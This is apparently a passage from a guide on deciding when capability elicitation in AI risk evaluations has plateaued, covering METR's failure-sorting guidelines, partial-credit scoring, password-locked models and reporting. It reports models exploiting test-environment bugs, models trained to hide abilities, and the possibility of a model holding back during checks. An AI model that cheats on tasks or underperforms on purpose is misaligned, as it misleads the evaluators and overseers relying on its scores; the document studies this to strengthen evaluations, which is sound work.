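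Jumps are probably more likely when the current configuration lacks something basic. In SWE-bench's retrieval setup, the model could not run code, and under CyberSecEval 2's original prompt it could not write down its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness kept little of the model's earlier thinking. Gains were often smaller when the agent could already act, see the results and remember them. On InterCode-CTF, the planning step added three tasks out of 85, and Tree of Thoughts added none. This pattern is based on a few famous cases, so it can help in choosing what to try next but is weak evidence of how likely a jump is.

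Stronger models may also need less elaborate scaffolds. According to SWE-bench's website, a 100-line Python scaffold scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, about twice GPT-4o's score a year earlier with the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tested. It is uncertain how much of this was real ability, because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems in training.

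Even if jumps are rare, an evaluator can't assume that nobody will find one. If each new scaffold has an independent 2% chance of a jump, a team that builds 20 has a 33% chance of finding at least one. If outsiders build 200, their chance is 98%, and an attacker can copy the one that worked. Copying a scaffold can take far less effort than searching for one. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to find its best scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold without any further search, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold.

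## Checking a plateau before accepting it, and reporting the stop

When a patience rule triggers, the team should read the failed runs before making any further attempts. This takes little effort and often shows that the next gain requires fixing an existing problem rather than finding a new idea.

### Reading the failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines that build a stopping rule out of this reading. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it a scaffold with at least chain-of-thought reasoning, a command line and some way to manage tasks too long for its context. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures by how easily more work would remove them:

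| Type of failure | Examples | On the tuning set | On the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the agent submits unchecked work with budget left | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix them | Leave them |
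| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix at least the five most important types, or patch them | Leave them, or patch them if that was the choice earlier |

The evaluator can stop when no unpatched spurious failures remain on the tuning set and they have either addressed all major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and are seeing new types of failure emerge.

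A patience rule can end a search before this exit condition is met, or keep it going afterwards. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because the scaffold cuts off the instructions. If five new prompts bring no gain, a patience of 5 ends the search, but METR's condition isn't met until somebody repairs the scaffold. Now suppose the team fixes five causes of failure, each fix adds 4 points, and the agent then gets far enough into the tasks to fail in new ways. METR's condition allows the team to stop, but a patience rule would not, because the score is still rising. Stopping after the top five causes is therefore a limit on effort, and a team that uses it shouldn't claim to have reached a plateau.

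Sorting the failures takes judgement. METR treats a failure as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and if it recurs, mostly in the same direction. This test works well for refusals but is harder to apply when the model lacks a tool. METR lists mental arithmetic as a real failure if the model can't avoid it, and as a tradeoff if the model could have used code. The multiplication tester who had only the bare prompt would have seen wrong digits, classed them as real failures, tried some better wording and stopped at about 5%. METR avoids this mistake by requiring a command line from the start, but an evaluator could still make it with any other tool that nobody has thought to provide.

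The guidelines require a summary of what went wrong in every failed run on the evaluation set. An outsider can check the work by comparing these summaries with the transcripts, which a score curve alone doesn't allow. Reruns and exclusions must not lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are natural clusters. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o provides a little evidence, since the agent succeeded after patching in 4 out of 10 runs that had previously failed. With only ten runs, the true share of failures that patching would rescue could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. METR also said it knew of no simple intervention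 (one that takes a few hours) that would substantially improve performance. Both findings can be true because correcting one mistake by hand is much easier than building a scaffold that prevents it everywhere.

By November 2025, METR was using a wider set of checks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR reviewed many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because someone who reads only failures will find faults that lowered the score but miss those that raised it.

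Successful runs need reading too, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed, and its measured time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

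METR considered none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but this is awkward for a claim that a model *can't* do something, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator can treat cheating as another fixable failure. The evaluator closes the loophole, states clearly what the task disallows, and runs it again.

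### Progress beneath a flat score

If the repairs don't raise the score, the next check is whether the agent is getting closer to success without reaching it. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent completes each with probability q, and it stops at the first step it fails. It solves the whole task with probability q¹⁰, and completes on average

q + q² + … + q¹⁰

steps. On a tuning set of 50 such tasks, this gives:

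| Success rate per step, q | Tasks solved out of 50, on average | Steps completed out of 10, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 29.9 | 7.6 |

An agent that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 completes more than twice as many steps but solves only one or two more tasks, a gain too small to count under most choices of δ. The team can capture this progress by giving partial credit for steps or counting how many runs reach each milestone. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR scored two long programming projects by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, but one attempt at a stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 did.

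For short answers, the team can check the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, if the developer provides access. That probability might rise from 0.1% to 5% over several prompts while a wrong answer remains the most likely. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a related measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Developers can use it to follow a model's progress during training, before ordinary benchmarks are informative.

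Another way to get a graded measure is to include tasks of very different lengths. In an example protocol, METR groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. It adds up the average success rates at all levels to get L, and converts the total into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on tasks ranging from a few minutes to a day, and 0 on anything longer. This gives an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. If the agent's success rate on tasks of one to four hours rose from 0.5 to 0.6, H would rise to nearly 2 hours. On a test of only week-long tasks, the agent would have scored zero both before and after that improvement. METR had not verified empirically that H rises smoothly with better elicitation, and it acknowledges that human working time is not a great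 measure of how hard a task is for a model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the same argument about model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that when abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, the cause is often all-or-nothing scoring. On arithmetic problems, they showed that a jump in exact answers could become a smooth rise when nearly correct answers got partial credit. Jason Wei, who led the chain-of-thought paper, replied that for many tasks people care about the exact answer. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities still appeared abruptly under continuous measures, once a model's training loss fell below a threshold.

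The argument explains jumps that come at the end of a series of small improvements. Scoring with partial credit would have shown those improvements, so an elicitation team would have had no reason to stop.

Coarse scoring doesn't explain jumps that come from changing the method. When Kojima and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, there were no intermediate prompts on which a finer score could have shown progress. Project Naptime's scores included partial credit and still jumped. So a rising partial score is a good reason to stay with a method family, but a flat one confirms only that this family has stalled.

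The team should choose its partial measure before looking at the results, because if it tracks ten measures, one will probably rise by luck. Even a real rise may not lead to success, since an agent can reach every early milestone by a route that can't produce the final answer.

### A new method family and a new team

The team should then try at least one new method family, preferably one that allows something the current configuration prevents. METR did a version of this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by trying two other scaffolds, OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one that automatically compacts long conversations. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the model's estimated time horizon with the Codex scaffold was below an hour.

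This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and had spent much less time refining the compacting scaffold than its own. A new scaffold family nearly always starts out less refined than the old one, so evaluators need to read its failures just as they read the old family's before its score means much.

Even then, the same people have chosen both families. METR's criterion for adequate elicitation is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score, and the most direct way to find out is to have another team try. The second team should get the tuning tasks and a working copy of the environment. The original team should probably withhold its best configuration at first, since people who start from an existing scaffold tend to modify it. After a week or so, the second team can see the original team's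 log and try to combine the two approaches.

In *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests, one with about 400 teams and the other with about 8,000. For a total of $7,500 in prizes, they got agents that finished in roughly the top tenth of the field or better. They propose elicitation bounties as a complement to in-house work. The result shows that outsiders can build strong agents cheaply, but the contests did not compare those agents with ones built by a good in-house team using the same model.

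A competition is also a poor fit for some of the cases where the answer matters most, because a developer can't easily post tasks about biological weapons in public or give thousands of strangers access to an unreleased model. And if nobody wins a small bounty, the most likely explanation may be that the people with good ideas didn't think it was worth their time.

The amount of independent effort needed depends on whose effort it represents. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the two groups' labour and skill. A red team (people who act as attackers) with 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents. It isn't more capable than everyone who works on open-source AI, but it can use any better scaffold they publish. The developer can therefore keep up by repeating the evaluation as methods advance,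 as long as the model stays on secure servers. If somebody steals the weights, the developer can still repeat the evaluation but can't withdraw the model.

### Testing the stopping rule on a known ability

None of these checks shows how often a team's stopping rule misses an ability the model has. Measuring that requires a model with an ability that someone else has hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the ability by further fine-tuning without the password. The score with the password provides a known ceiling,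 which a normal elicitation search lacks.

On tasks that need a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For programming and mathematics, 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice test MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries little information about how to answer well. Demonstrations from one part of a task also unlocked the rest, and fine-tuning could recover abilities locked with a different password. When good demonstrations weren't available but the researchers could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often worked, though less reliably.

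The failures are more useful for someone choosing a stopping rule. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but below its own ceiling, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. In another task, where the model had to explain the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations also left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. In both cases, a plot of the score against the number of demonstrations would have shown a convincing plateau even though the model could do better. Switching to samples from the original strong model always brought the score very close to the ceiling.

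Real evaluators don't have those samples. When a model is better than its human testers at a task, human demonstrations may have the same role that Llama 7B had. Redwood Research adds that a model's best strategy can be unlike anything a person would do. On METR's research tasks, for instance, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested methods of elicitation, but a team can use the same models to test its stopping rule. Somebody outside the team locks the model and keeps the password. The team runs its normal search and stops when its rule says so. If S_locked is the score without the password before any elicitation, S_password the score with it, and S_stop the best score when the search ends, the share of the hidden ability that the team recovered is

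R = (S_stop − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

In an invented example, a model scores 10% locked and 60% with the password. A team that only rewords prompts stops at 14% with a patience of 5, so R, the share of that gap it recovers, is 8%. With a patience of 20 it reaches 16%, and R is 12%. After fine-tuning on one demonstration, the score is 55%, and R is 90%. Quadrupling the patience hardly helped; the problem was that the team's list of method families left out fine-tuning. Ideally the team also gets some models with nothing hidden, so that it can't simply continue until it finds something.

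In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggested a test in which the evaluator runs the whole elicitation process on a password-locked model and confirms that the lock doesn't change the final score. At the time, METR did not think this needed to be a firm requirement.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later made the hidden abilities harder to reach by training locked models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the models' performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a programming task. An evaluator who had tested a prompt-based search only on multiple-choice questions would have been far too confident in it.

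Redwood Research describes three limits of these tests. First, people deliberately built the models to underperform, and a model that holds back for its own reasons might use a different mechanism. Second, a sufficiently capable model might hold back while the test itself is being checked. Third, the method can measure recovery only up to a level that somebody has already seen, so it can't reveal an ability for which no one has the password.

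That last limit matters most for ordinary elicitation. A little fine-tuning removes a locked model's trained habit of answering badly, but a model that can't multiply because it has no calculator has no such habit to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what tools, scaffolds or very large training runs would add. A team with R close to 1 can be fairly confident that it would notice a model holding back in a similar way, but it has learned little about whether the team itself would have thought of a scaffold like Project Naptime.

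### What to report

A score and the words "performance plateaued" leave a reader with no way to judge the stop. The report needs to contain at least the following:

| Item | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The stopping rule and the date the team fixed it | Whether the team chose the rule to suit the scores |
| The score of every attempt, in order | How long the flat stretch was compared with the search before it |
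| Staff time, computation and days of access | How the effort compares with an attacker's |
| Method families tried, and known ones not tried | Which configurations the plateau covers |
| Remaining failures, by type and number | How much a few repairs might add |
| The safety margin and the reason for its size | Whether it is larger than recent jumps |
| Events that reopen the question | When the result stops being valid |

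METR's guidelines cover part of this list. Besides the description of each failure, METR asks evaluators to list any red flags, such as failures on easy tasks or a much higher score on the tuning set than on the evaluation set. Evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team checks these declarations afterwards by trying to beat the score.

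The first declaration requires evaluators to vouch only that no *known* approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce such a gain in that time, and evaluators don't have to rule this out. That is a reasonable standard for a small team, but people try roughly that many strategies in a week after a popular model's release, so the safety margin has to cover gains the evaluators couldn't predict.

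METR (2024) tried to estimate how large that margin should be by measuring how much later improvements raised the scores of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With a margin of M, the claim that a model with a best score of B is below the threshold T requires

B + M < T

A team without better evidence can start by setting the margin M to the largest gain that a single new family produced in its own search. This is crude, but a margin of 5 points is hard to defend if the last new scaffold added 15 points.

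Developers can also treat the result as valid for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum's report notes that outside techniques often improve rapidly after a release, and that developers may specify when to reassess a model. A reassessment date is easy to enforce, but it works best alongside a list of events that prompt an earlier review. For example, if a new public scaffold doubles scores on a similar benchmark, developers should reconsider the result the same week, even if the next reassessment is four months away.

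The Forum is less specific about when to stop. Like Shah and colleagues, it ties the effort to what a realistic attacker could achieve. It suggests that developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation when a model is only a little better than the last one, but that a bigger jump in capability may need more experiments. This is sensible, but readers can't hold a developer to it unless the developer also publishes its estimate of what an attacker could achieve and its record of the search.

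METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is closer to a full account. It includes a curve of performance against tokens, which shows only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, though each attempt could use 32 million. Its dated history of access shows that METR had about two weeks with the model. OpenAI warned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results, so METR collected its main results after that date. METR shared a preliminary report two days after the warning. The report also lists what METR accepted without independent verification, such as OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

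METR projected the trend in time horizons forward instead of adding a fixed margin. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, below the 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophic risks in question. The projection assumes no breakthroughs, so it covers steady improvement but not a sudden jump from a new kind of scaffold.

Sometimes an evaluator should report that the evaluation couldn't settle the question. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not score above the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR declined to endorse any of its three estimates. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, so the conclusion doesn't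 depend on the search having been exhaustive.

Developers tend to put the verdicts first in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says that none reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The stopping rule matters mainly for the self-improvement verdict, the only one in which the models fall short of a threshold.

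### An invented report and a verdict

Suppose a team tests whether a model can solve half of a set of difficult laboratory-planning tasks, and submits this summary:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With comparable effort, nobody could get the model to solve 50% of these tasks |
| Stopping rule | Leave a family after 4 distinct ideas without a gain of 4 points; end the search after the last family on the list. Fixed on 2 March, before the first attempt |
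| Best score after each family, on 80 tuning tasks with four runs each | Direct-answer prompts 12%; reasoning prompts 21%; agents with tools 33%; agents that pick from several solutions 35% |
| Effort | 27 attempts, six staff-weeks, $18,000 of computation |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning |
| Failed runs of the best configuration | 208 of 320: wrong technical reasoning 92, out of context 56, stop response with budget left 36, tool crash 24 |
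| Final score | 32.5% on 40 evaluation tasks, used once |
| Safety margin | 10 points |
| Reopen if | The developer releases a new version of the model |

A reviewer should reject the claim but accept the plateau, because the team fixed its stopping rule in advance, made real attempts in four families and kept good records. More work of the same kind would probably add little.

But 60 of the 208 failures, or 19% of all runs, are stop responses and tool crashes, which METR would class as spurious. If the evaluation set has the same share of them and repairs turned every one into a success, the final score would be about 51%, above the threshold. If only four in ten of the repaired runs succeeded, as with METR's patched GPT-4o runs, the score would be 40%, and adding the team's own margin would bring it to exactly 50%.

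The margin is too small in any case. Giving the model tools added 12 points in this search, and with 40 evaluation tasks the standard error alone could be as much as 7 points. The team also left out fine-tuning, which an attacker with stolen weights would be likely to try early. The reopening condition doesn't cover new scaffolds for the current model.

The reviewer would send the report back and ask the team to repair the scaffold, rerun the failures and fine-tune the model on a few good demonstrations. The team would also need new evaluation tasks for the revised score, because it has already seen how the model does on the 40 it set aside.
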